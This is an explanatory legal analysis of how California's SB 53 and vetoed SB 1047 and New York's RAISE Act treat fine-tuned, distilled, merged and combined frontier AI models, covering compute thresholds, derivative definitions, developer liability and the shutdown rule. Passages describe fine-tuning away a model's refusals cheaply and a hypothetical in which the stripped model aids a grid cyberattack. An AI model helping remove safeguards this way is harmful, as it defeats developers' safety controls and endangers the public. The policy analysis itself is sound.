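# Derivative, fine-tuned and combined models under California and New York frontier AI laws

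## What do these laws regulate, and how do models come to be changed or combined?

California and New York each have a law on frontier AI models, the general-purpose models that take the most computing power to train. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. All three texts rely on the same training threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations, and lawmakers mostly had in mind a company that trains a very large model and offers it to the public.

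Before much of the AI that people use reaches them, someone has retrained a model, made a smaller one from it, combined it with another or connected it to other software. Whoever makes these changes is often not the company that trained the original model.

### Training compute and why lawmakers count it

A model of this kind consists of weights, which are numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Some of the largest models have a trillion or more. During training, a computer runs text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted the next word, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes.

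Engineers estimate the number of training operations with a rule of thumb of about six operations per weight in use for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. For 1 trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold of 10^26. For 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, it is 6.3 × 10^24, about a sixteenth of the threshold.

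SB 53's findings do not explain why the legislature chose compute as its measure. But the law does list what California's Department of Technology must consider when it recommends updates to the definitions. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, the department must consider whether a developer can tell before training whether the law will apply, how complicated that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute fits these criteria well, because a company budgets for it before training, it is a single number, and buying it leaves records. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists, and even then competent testers may disagree.

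SB 1047's drafters meant to use those records. Under the bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the operator of a large computing cluster had to identify any customer who used enough capacity to train a regulated model. The rule covered clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

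Compute also roughly tracks ability, since larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. A high threshold spares small firms, which is one of SB 53's stated aims. But compute remains a proxy, and the legislature conceded in the same findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that another law may then be necessary.

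### How people change a model

A base model is a trained model from which someone makes a changed version. A modifier is a person or company that changes a model someone else trained.

Fine-tuning is the most common change. For example, an insurer takes a trained model and trains it further on a few thousand past customer letters, each paired with a good reply, until the model answers in the insurer's style. The procedure is the same as in the original training but uses far less text. If the base model has a trillion weights and the letters total 10 million tokens, fine-tuning takes about 6 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the threshold.

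Reinforcement learning also adjusts the weights, but it uses scores instead of example answers. For example, a company that sells a homework app might have a model attempt thousands of algebra problems, several times each. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to correct ones. This can take a lot of compute because the model has to generate every attempt before the program can check it.

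Merging models takes almost no computation. Suppose a travel company has two fine-tuned versions of one base model, one good at Spanish and the other good at hotel bookings. An engineer can average their weights, number by number, and often get a single model with much of both skills. If each model has a trillion weights, this takes a few trillion operations, far below the threshold of a hundred trillion trillion.

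Knowledge distillation, by contrast, usually produces a separate, smaller model. For example, a phone maker that wants to offer offline translation might have a large model translate millions of sentences, then train a small model on the results. The small model acquires some of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute used to train the large one. According to a law-firm alert on JD Supra, New York's original text described distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

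### How people build products around a model

A modifier can also change the software around a model without changing its weights. For example, someone might ask a phone assistant to book a table for Friday. The model itself only produces text, but the company behind the app has written software that recognises certain text as a command, carries it out (by searching for restaurants or adding a calendar entry, say) and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next command. Engineers call such attachments tools. They can greatly affect what a model gets done, but they add nothing to its training compute.

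Routing combines several models in a service that looks to the customer like one assistant. A bank's chat service may send a question about opening hours to a small, cheap model and a question about remortgaging to a large one, while a third model only sorts the incoming questions. Both the bank's service and the phone assistant are combined systems, in which several models, or a model with tools and other software, work as one product.

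How much others can change or combine models without the original developer depends on who holds the weights. Many companies keep the weights on their own machines and sell access over the internet. Some also let customers fine-tune models there, with the customer supplying the examples and the developer running the training. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights. For example, a school's technician can install the model on the school's server, fine-tune it on the school's worksheets and connect it to the timetable, and the company that trained it won't know or be able to take it back.

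Developers also use these techniques together. A small software firm might download an open-weight model, merge it with a version that a hobbyist posted online, fine-tune the result on legal contracts, give it a search tool and put a router in front of it. SB 1047 mentions fine-tuning, tools and integration with other software. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act name fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and add a phrase for other material modifications. None of the three mentions merging or routing by name.

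### Where the laws stand

| Text | Passage | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Passed August 2024 | Vetoed September 2024; never law |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Original RAISE Act (New York) | Passed June 2025; signed 19 December 2025 | Replaced 27 March 2026 |
| Amended RAISE Act (New York) | Passed March 2026; signed 27 March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; developer registration open since 10 November 2026 |

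New York has two rows because its original text was replaced. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text, she had already agreed with the legislature to change it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one, much of which matches SB 53 word for word.

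The amendment also moved the starting date to January 2027. The original was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Counted from 19 December 2025, that was 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the replacement, so on paper the original may have been in force for about a week. Companies preparing for January 2027 need only the amended text, but the original still matters for the treatment of distilled models.

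### What developers must do, and who enforces it

SB 1047 would have regulated developers' conduct, requiring them to take reasonable care not to produce a model, or a derivative of one, that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. It would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and from 2026 it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. California's Attorney General could have sued over violations. The penalty for the gravest violations would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for a repeat.

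SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. It applies to frontier developers, broadly those who have trained a model above the threshold, and places heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, essentially the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risk from using its own models internally.

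Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

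New York's amended act has the same core of frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, but differs in reporting speed and supervision. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. A missing or false statement can cost $1,000 a day.

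In both states, the attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers. A start-up that crossed the compute threshold would have to file transparency and incident reports, but neither state's attorney general could seek penalties under these provisions if it failed to do so.

The New York office is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. In September 2026, Hochul named Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer, as its deputy director and first full-time employee (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to use it. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to pursue violations. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit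 to Enforce RAISE Act* reported that the unit was still hiring.

Because the two enacted laws focus on disclosure rather than conduct, the practical question when somebody changes a model is more often whether anyone has to publish or report anything. Under SB 1047, a harmful altered copy could have raised the question of whether the original developer had taken enough care.

### Could federal law displace them?

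Federal law could preempt, or override, state AI laws. California's SB 53 says it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order does not repeal a state statute by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

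*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year bar on state AI laws in a June 2026 draft bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the draft as covering laws "targeting the development of AI models", so the California and New York laws seem likely to be covered. A Senate draft in September went further on both preemption and federal oversight. It would override state AI laws and give the federal government power to stop the release of unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

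Federal preemption was still under debate at the beginning of December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a discussion in which a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate took competing positions on it. Meanwhile, states have kept passing AI laws, and Illinois has become the third with a frontier AI law, by the count in *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

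For now, a company that builds its product on someone else's model has to work from the text of the state laws. It needs to know which changed models count as frontier models, whether the company that trained the base model or the one that modified it is responsible for the changed model, and whether a combined system counts if every model inside it stays below 10^26 operations.

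## When did SB 1047 treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, and when as a version of the old one?

Under SB 1047, only a very large fine-tuning run would have turned someone else's model into a new one. The company that paid for such a run would have become the new model's developer and taken on a developer's duties. The bill's drafters wanted a model produced by a smaller run to remain a "derivative" of the base model, and the company that trained the base model to keep some responsibility for it. The wording they settled on in August 2024 does not quite achieve this, and read literally it leaves out most of the fine-tuning that people do.

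### The definitions in the final text

According to the final text of SB 1047 in AGORA, a developer could create a covered model either by training one from scratch with more than 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million, or by fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. The developer would have estimated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of the run, even if it owned the chips or had a discount. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the two operation counts by regulation, but not the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation.

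The bill then listed four kinds of covered model derivative:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy with post-training modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning";
- a copy that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million;
- a copy combined with other software.

SB 1047 defined "fine-tuning" as adjusting the weights of a covered model or a derivative by exposing it to additional data. An insurer that trains such a model on its old letters is clearly fine-tuning it. Averaging the weights of two models changes the weights without exposing either model to additional data, so merging probably fell outside the definition.

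"Post-training modification" was a much broader term, covering any means of modifying a model's capabilities. The bill's examples were fine-tuning, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and integration into other software. Because the term included fine-tuning, the drafters had to exclude fine-tuning from the second item on the list and give it a separate item.

The bill defined a "developer" as a person who performed the "initial training" of a covered model, but the definition also included anyone who fine-tuned a covered model or a derivative using more compute and money than the fine-tuning thresholds. In effect, the bill treated a large enough fine-tuning run as creating a new model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of a June version of the bill, responsibility at the threshold "switches over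 to the party that fine-tuned the model".

### What the thresholds come to in money

Suppose a GPU, the kind of chip companies use to train models, rents for $2 an hour and performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second. Real prices and speeds vary a good deal. The chip performs 1.44×10^18 useful operations in an hour, so a dollar buys 7.2×10^17.

At that rate, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, and 3×10^25 operations, the fine-tuning threshold, cost about $42 million. Any run that reaches the fine-tuning threshold therefore costs about four times what the $10 million condition requires, so that condition has no effect and the operation count decides whether a fine-tuned model is new.

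This would change if computing became cheap enough. At the same chip speed, 3×10^25 operations cost less than $10 million once the hourly price drops below 48 cents. The *Guide to SB 1047* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) presumed in August 2024 that this would happen by January 2027. From then on, the dollar figure would have been the deciding one, and the agency could not have lowered it.

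Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below both thresholds. The insurer's run of about 6×10^19 operations would cost roughly $83. Fine-tuning the same model would cost $10 million only if the insurer used about 1.2 trillion tokens of letters instead of 10 million tokens.

### The missing cheap fine-tunes

The insurer's $83 model is not a new covered model. It ought to count as a derivative, but the item on fine-tuned copies leaves it out by covering only runs that cost more than $10 million. At the assumed prices, those are runs of between about 7.2×10^24 and 3×10^25 operations.

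| Size of the fine-tuning run | Costs $10 million or less | Costs more than $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3×10^25 operations | Neither | Derivative of the base model |
| Above 3×10^25 operations | Neither | New covered model |

The mistake looks like a logical slip. A fine-tuned model had to meet both a compute condition and a cost condition to count as new. A model that misses either is not new, so the derivative category should have covered runs that used less than 3×10^25 operations *or* cost no more than $10 million. The drafters reversed the compute condition but copied the cost condition unchanged. They also indexed the $10 million to inflation in the definition of a covered model but not in the definition of a derivative, which again suggests that somebody pasted the phrase from one definition into the other.

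The literal reading becomes even stranger as computing gets cheaper. Once 3×10^25 operations cost less than $10 million, no run can cost more than $10 million without exceeding the compute limit, so no model can qualify as a fine-tuned derivative. If Mowshowitz was right about prices, that would have happened by about the time the agency's first update to the thresholds was due.

A company that released an open-weight covered model would have had to take care over someone else's $20 million modification but not over an $83 one. That distinction is hard to justify, because even a small fine-tuning run can change how a model behaves. The Assembly committee's analysis cited OpenAI's statement that its models begin to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples.

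If the insurer only fine-tuned the model, it falls outside two other parts of the definitions, the one for unmodified copies and the one for modifications unrelated to fine-tuning. The second might cover the model if the insurer also gave it a search tool, because that part does not require the unrelated modification to be the only one.

The item on copies combined with other software is more promising, since a model in use nearly always runs inside another program. But it would not clearly cover a file of fine-tuned weights that a hobbyist has posted for download and nobody has run. Reading it that broadly would also make the item on fine-tuned copies almost redundant, and courts are usually reluctant to read a statute that way.

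SB 1047's drafters would have had no need to list fine-tuned copies as derivatives if every fine-tuned copy of a covered model were itself a covered model. This undermines the argument that the insurer's model is still a covered model, with the company that performed the initial training as its developer. That argument relies on the initial training having used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, which fine-tuning on a few letters does not change.

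"The cost of which" could also be read as referring to the 3×10^25 operations that form the limit, rather than the smaller amount that the person modifying the model actually used. On that reading, every cheap fine-tune is a derivative as long as 3×10^25 operations cost more than $10 million. Once they cost less than that, no fine-tune counts as a derivative under this category, and it is empty again.

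A court would probably have accepted one of these repairs. Section 7 of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required courts to construe the act liberally to "effectuate its purposes", and leaving out nearly all derivatives is hard to reconcile with the purpose of covering them. Still, the plain text would have supported a developer facing a penalty.

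### When the cost clause arrived, and how people read it

The drafters added the $10 million figure late. The California Legislature's 3 July 2024 text has the limit of 3×10^25 operations in both definitions but no dollar figure in either fine-tuning clause. By 22 August, both clauses included the $10 million figure, most likely through amendments that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, made in mid-August.

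Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained the purpose of those amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that anyone who fine-tunes a model using less than $10 million of compute "is not considered a 'developer'" and owes nothing under the bill. He does not suggest that the original developer should stop being responsible for the resulting model. The drafters could have achieved what he describes by putting the dollar figure only in the definitions of a covered model and a developer, but they also added it to the derivative category, which had a different effect.

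Commentators at the time described the category in several incompatible ways:

- Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a law firm, repeated the cost clause as it stood.
- Pillsbury, another firm, left the clause out and listed fine-tuned covered models as derivatives whatever the cost.
- Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, wrote that a fine-tuned derivative needed *at least* 3×10^25 operations worth more than $10 million, which is the test for a new covered model.
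- The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defined a derivative as any copy or modified version.

Mowshowitz came closest to the rule the drafters presumably intended. In his account, the original developer remains responsible if the fine-tuning costs less than $10 million *or* stays under the compute threshold, but the statutory wording lacks that "or".

The two ideas were easy to confuse. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that *models* fine-tuned for less than $10 million were exempt, whereas Calvin had written that the exemption covered the *people* fine-tuning them. Taken at face value, the article's wording matches the literal reading of the derivative clause.

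None of these accounts mentions the gap in SB 1047's description of derivatives. Someone else may well have noticed it, but the text no longer needed correcting after Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

### How the line moved between April and August

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill, from its introduction on 7 February to the final print of 3 September. The bill's criteria for distinguishing a new model from a version of an old one changed three times after the April text.

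| Text | When did fine-tuning produce a model that was no longer a derivative? |
|---|---|
| 8 April | Never |
| 5 June | Above 25 percent of the compute used to train the original |
| 3 July | At 3×10^25 operations |
| 22 August and final | At 3×10^25 operations, if they cost more than $10 million |

The April text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined "covered model" more broadly. It included any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained with enough compute that one could expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024 on common benchmarks. As training methods improve, developers can get the same performance from less compute, so the performance test would have covered smaller and smaller training runs over time.

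That text placed the main duties on developers of "nonderivative" covered models. It defined a derivative as any copy of a model, modified or not, or any combination of a model with other software. Only an "entirely independently trained" model was not a derivative. A fine-tuned model would still have been a derivative even if fine-tuning it took more compute than the original developer had used to train the model.

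On 5 June the California Legislature printed a version of the bill that dropped the performance test, added the $100 million cost condition and introduced the 25 percent threshold. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* called derivative models a "sticking point" and noted that the bill would free developers from many of the requirements for such models. Mowshowitz accepted that some of the changes were good clarifications, but in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* he called the loss of the performance test "The Big Flip" and blamed it on industry lobbyists and false claims about the bill.

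A threshold set as a percentage depends on how much compute was used to train the base model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold would have been 2.5×10^25, and for one trained with 10^27, it would have been 2.5×10^26. Someone modifying downloaded weights would therefore have needed to know how much compute the original developer had used, and developers do not always publish that.

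Within two weeks the Assembly committee proposed a fixed number, 3×10^25. Its analysis does not explain why it preferred a number to a percentage, though a fixed number means the modifier does not have to find out the original figure. The analysis does explain why the "nonderivative" wording needed to be removed. A derivative could be an unmodified copy, and the definition did not require anyone other than the original developer to own it, so a company could train a model, copy it to different hardware and claim that the copy was exempt. The committee closed this loophole by making developers responsible for "covered models and covered model derivatives."

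The committee had doubts about its own threshold, which would require the original developer to guarantee a model's safety through fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third as much compute as the original training. It wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible". It noted that leaked specifications suggested OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while the 50 to 100 examples that begin to change a model's behaviour come to about 200,000 tokens, or one for every 65 million used in training. The committee therefore let a state body revise the compute thresholds from 2027, as evidence came in about how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe.

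The August amendments partly undid that answer. Calvin described the $10 million floor as permanent protection for the open-source ecosystem, because no agency could change it and small fine-tuning runs would never create obligations. But the committee had wanted the threshold to be adjustable in case small runs turned out to be dangerous. With the floor in place, anyone who spent less than $10 million would not have become a developer, however low the agency set the operation count.

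### When several people fine-tune one after another

Suppose company A fine-tunes an open-weight covered model with 2×10^25 operations, about $28 million at the earlier prices, and posts the result. Company B downloads it and fine-tunes it with another 2×10^25. Together they have used 4×10^25 operations, which is over the threshold, but neither company has reached it alone.

According to Calvin, neither company would have been a developer. He wrote that the August amendments made clear that a person has obligations only after doing the full threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves. The reason was that an open-weight model may have undergone an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release, so B could otherwise reach the threshold without being able to know it.

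The definition of a developer supports counting each fine-tuning run separately, since it is based on what one person did. The definitions of the models are less clear, because they refer to a model or a copy and the compute used to fine-tune it, without mentioning who did the work. If the two runs are added together, B's model exceeds the compute limit for derivatives and looks like a new covered model, yet neither A nor B qualifies as its developer. Counting each run separately makes more sense, and it keeps B's model a derivative of the original.

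If B instead uses 3.5×10^25 operations, at a cost of about $49 million, it becomes a developer. This is true even though B started from A's modified version rather than the original, because the August text added derivatives to the models that a new developer could start from. The drafters presumably forgot to make the same addition to the definition of a covered model, which still mentions only fine-tuning "a covered model".

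The bill's omission of cheap fine-tunes creates a worse problem here. If A's change was only the $83 kind, A's version is, on a literal reading, neither a covered model nor a derivative. B could then spend $49 million fine-tuning it without having fine-tuned either one, as the bill defines them. A company that wanted to avoid becoming a developer could have arranged for someone else to make a trivial change first.

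Calvin expected common-law standards to stop people from coordinating their fine-tuning runs to evade the threshold, and a court would probably not have accepted an $83 intermediate step as a way around it. The case would have been harder if B had coordinated with nobody and had simply downloaded the most popular version of the model, which a stranger had already fine-tuned.

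## How far would SB 1047 have held the original developer responsible for other people's changes?

Anyone whose fine-tuning of a covered model fell below SB 1047's thresholds would have had no duties under the bill, so only the original developer would have had any. Some of those duties would have applied to every derivative, including copies on other people's computers, while others would have applied only to derivatives "controlled by" the developer. Critics and supporters in the 2024 debate over open-weight models were often talking about different duties.

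### Which duties followed a copy out of the developer's hands?

The table sorts the main duties in the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Developer's duty | Did it extend to derivatives outside the developer's control? |
|---|---|
| Test whether derivatives pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes |
| Take reasonable care to build in safeguards against critical harm | Yes |
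| Take reasonable care to make harm traceable to the model or derivative behind it | Yes, "to the extent reasonably possible" |
| Not release a model if it or a derivative poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | No |
| Protect against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | No |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | No |

A developer would mostly carry out the duties in the first four rows before releasing a model. The remaining duties require continuing access to the computer running the model, or at least knowledge of what happens there. In effect, the developer would have had to foresee what other people might do to its model, but would not have had to police them after release.

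SB 1047 would have required the developer's safety protocol to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications and addressed the possibility that someone would use the model to create another covered model. A developer that tested only the version it planned to release would not have complied.

Tracing harm to a derivative would have been harder. A developer might hide a mark in the model's output, but anyone who can alter the weights may be able to remove it. The limit to what was reasonably possible would probably have excused a developer who tried and failed.

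The bill did not define "controlled". A copy on a hobbyist's computer is plainly outside the developer's control. If an insurer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service and the result stays on the developer's machines, the developer probably controls that version. The developer would then have had to protect it, report incidents affecting it and be able to shut it down. When shutting it down, the developer would have had to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure.

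### How much care, and how close a link to the harm?

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law: the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Until August 2024, the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, which it defined only as something short of full or practical certainty. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, judged that "reasonable assurance" probably required more than "reasonable care", but that courts have hundreds of years of precedent for reasonable care.

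A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. A disaster would not by itself have proved that the developer had failed to take reasonable care.

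A model also had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. The August amendments added "materially", which the bill did not define. Mowshowitz took it to mean a significant contribution that made a difference to the outcome. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would often apply a "but-for" test, asking whether the wrongdoer could have caused the harm without the model.

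Two exclusions narrowed this further. The first applied to harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere. To rely on this exclusion, a developer could have pointed to a library, a search engine or a model too small for the bill to cover, but not to another covered model.

The second excluded any harm that the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model had neither caused nor materially enabled. As an example, Calvin said the original developer would not be liable if a bad actor made a safe model dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch.

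That defence would rarely have helped much. Covered models cost more than $100 million to train, so few criminals could have built one from scratch. Releasing weights was also one of the acts on the list, so a company could not have argued that its role ended when someone else downloaded them. It would have done better to argue that the criminal could have managed just as well with a smaller model or no model at all.

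### From release to harm: one case

Suppose a company trains a model with 2×10^26 operations, which costs about $278 million at $2 per chip-hour, and publishes the weights. A stranger spends $3,000 fine-tuning the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then posts the new version online. Another person uses it to get precise instructions for a cyberattack on a power grid. The attack does $600 million of damage, which is above the bill's $500 million threshold for critical harm.

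Before training began, the developer would have needed a safety protocol that covered other people's modifications. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the work. No reasonable developer could have assumed that the safeguards would remain in place after publication, so a competent tester would have removed them and examined what the model could do without them. According to Brookings, a committed person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

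When a model's weights are open, training it to refuse dangerous requests does little to reduce the risk, because anyone can remove the refusals for a few dollars. The duty to build in safeguards might therefore have required the developer to consider longer-lasting precautions, such as leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data. If the model was still dangerous, the only precaution left would have been to keep the weights private.

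After the attack, the company would not have had to recall or disable the stranger's copy. To obtain a civil penalty, the Attorney General would have had to establish roughly the following:

- The company broke one of its duties, for example by releasing the model despite an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- The model gave the attacker material help, beyond what an ordinary person could have found elsewhere.
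- The company's breach caused the damage.

If the company's own engineers had removed the safeguards, seen the model plan such an attack and released it anyway, the Attorney General would have had a strong case. If the engineers had tested thoroughly and found nothing, and the attacker had later got more out of the model than the engineers could, the company would probably have met the standard. A company that never tested modified versions would clearly have broken the law, but if good tests would also have found nothing, it could have argued that skipping the tests caused no harm.

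The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been about $28 million, a tenth of the cost of the training compute. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, which might have been much larger. The penalty clause did not require $500 million of damage. If the attack had done only $50 million, the company could still have faced a penalty for a release that carried an unreasonable risk of worse harm.

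SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. The developer's licence could still have banned cyberattacks, but the developer could not have enforced a clause requiring everyone who downloaded the weights to cover its liability under the bill.

Neither the stranger nor the attacker would have owed anything under SB 1047, though both could have faced prosecution or lawsuits under other laws, which the bill left in place. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, argued in a letter to Senator Wiener that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be "subject to the law". This confuses the model with the person, because a lightly modified copy could be a derivative without the person who modified it becoming a developer.

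Read literally, the bill's faulty list of derivatives leaves out a $3,000 fine-tune, but this omission would probably not have protected the company. The company published the weights of a covered model, and the release ban also applied to harm that the covered model itself would materially enable. The Attorney General could have argued that the original model enabled the attack through the stranger's version.

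Now suppose the stranger is a company that spends $50 million on fine-tuning, enough to cross the threshold. It becomes a developer and must write its own protocol and decide whether to release the model. In Mowshowitz's account, the resulting model is then that company's responsibility rather than the original developer's. Wiener similarly told reporters in September that developers are not responsible when someone turns an open model into what is effectively a different one, according to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024).

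The bill's wording left some overlap between the two companies' responsibilities. The original developer's protocol still had to address the use of its model to create another covered model in a way that might enable critical harm, and the exclusion for harm unconnected with the developer's own acts did not mention heavy fine-tuning. The $50 million of further training would have made it harder to blame the first release, which would have given the original developer a much better defence but not guaranteed immunity.

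### Did the shutdown rule ban open weights?

The shutdown rule drew some of the fiercest criticism. A developer cannot switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so requiring that ability would amount to a ban on publishing weights. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) warned that this "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might delete, and that students would lose access to the models they study.

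Wiener had already rejected this reading. On 1 July 2024, he wrote to two of the bill's opponents that the shutdown rule had never been meant for models outside the developer's control, and that a recent amendment made this "crystal clear" (*Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*). On 11 August, he also told Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, that developers no longer have to be able to shut down a model once they have open-sourced it (*Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus understood the bill the same way in his reply to Li, *Dear Fei-Fei*.

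The text was less clear than Wiener claimed. The 20 June amendment required the developer to shut down only those *derivatives* it controlled, and unmodified copies counted as derivatives. But the same definition required the shutdown of "a covered model", with no mention of control. Andreessen Horowitz pointed this out on 2 August and concluded that the rule applied to every covered model, wherever it was. Brookings, which thought many attacks on the bill were unfair, called this criticism "more ambiguous" and agreed that the wording could have caused confusion.

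The August amendments fixed the problem by adding "controlled by a developer" to the covered model as well. After that, it was wrong to claim that the shutdown rule banned open weights. Mowshowitz thought the exemption was, if anything, too generous, because open models escaped a safety requirement that closed models had to meet, and nobody could shut down an open model if that became necessary.

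Andreessen Horowitz also complained that start-ups relying on a model hosted by its developer could suddenly lose access if the Attorney General obtained a court order against the developer. Calvin noted that the August amendments removed full shutdown and deletion from the list of remedies, but a court could still have issued an injunction. A start-up with its own downloaded copy would have been safer, even though critics expected the rule to destroy open models.

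### Was it like blaming the maker of a motor?

Other critics objected to holding developers responsible for misuse at all. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain, made this case in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad* (2024). He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, he argued, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. He wanted lawmakers to regulate applications instead. He added that nobody knew how to stop people from fine-tuning the safeguards out of an open model.

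Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which build or distribute open software and models, gave the example of a word processor, whose developer cannot give assurance that nobody will type a ransom note on it. They were especially worried about having to identify tests that would give "reasonable assurance" about derivatives, which other people would make later and in ways the original developer could not know.

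A week after their letter of 8 August, Wiener's amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which dealt with much of their complaint about the standard. The developer still had to test for risks from derivatives, but only as carefully as a reasonable developer would. Marcus had similarly told Li that the bill asked for "reasonable safeguards" against severe risks and did not require developers to eliminate those risks.

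The comparisons also leave out the link the bill required between the product and the harm. A word processor does not materially enable a ransom note, because the note is just as easy to write by hand. A motor helps a bomb move but contributes nothing to the explosion, and a bomb maker could easily buy another one. The bill targeted models that supply the dangerous part themselves, such as instructions an attacker could not otherwise have obtained.

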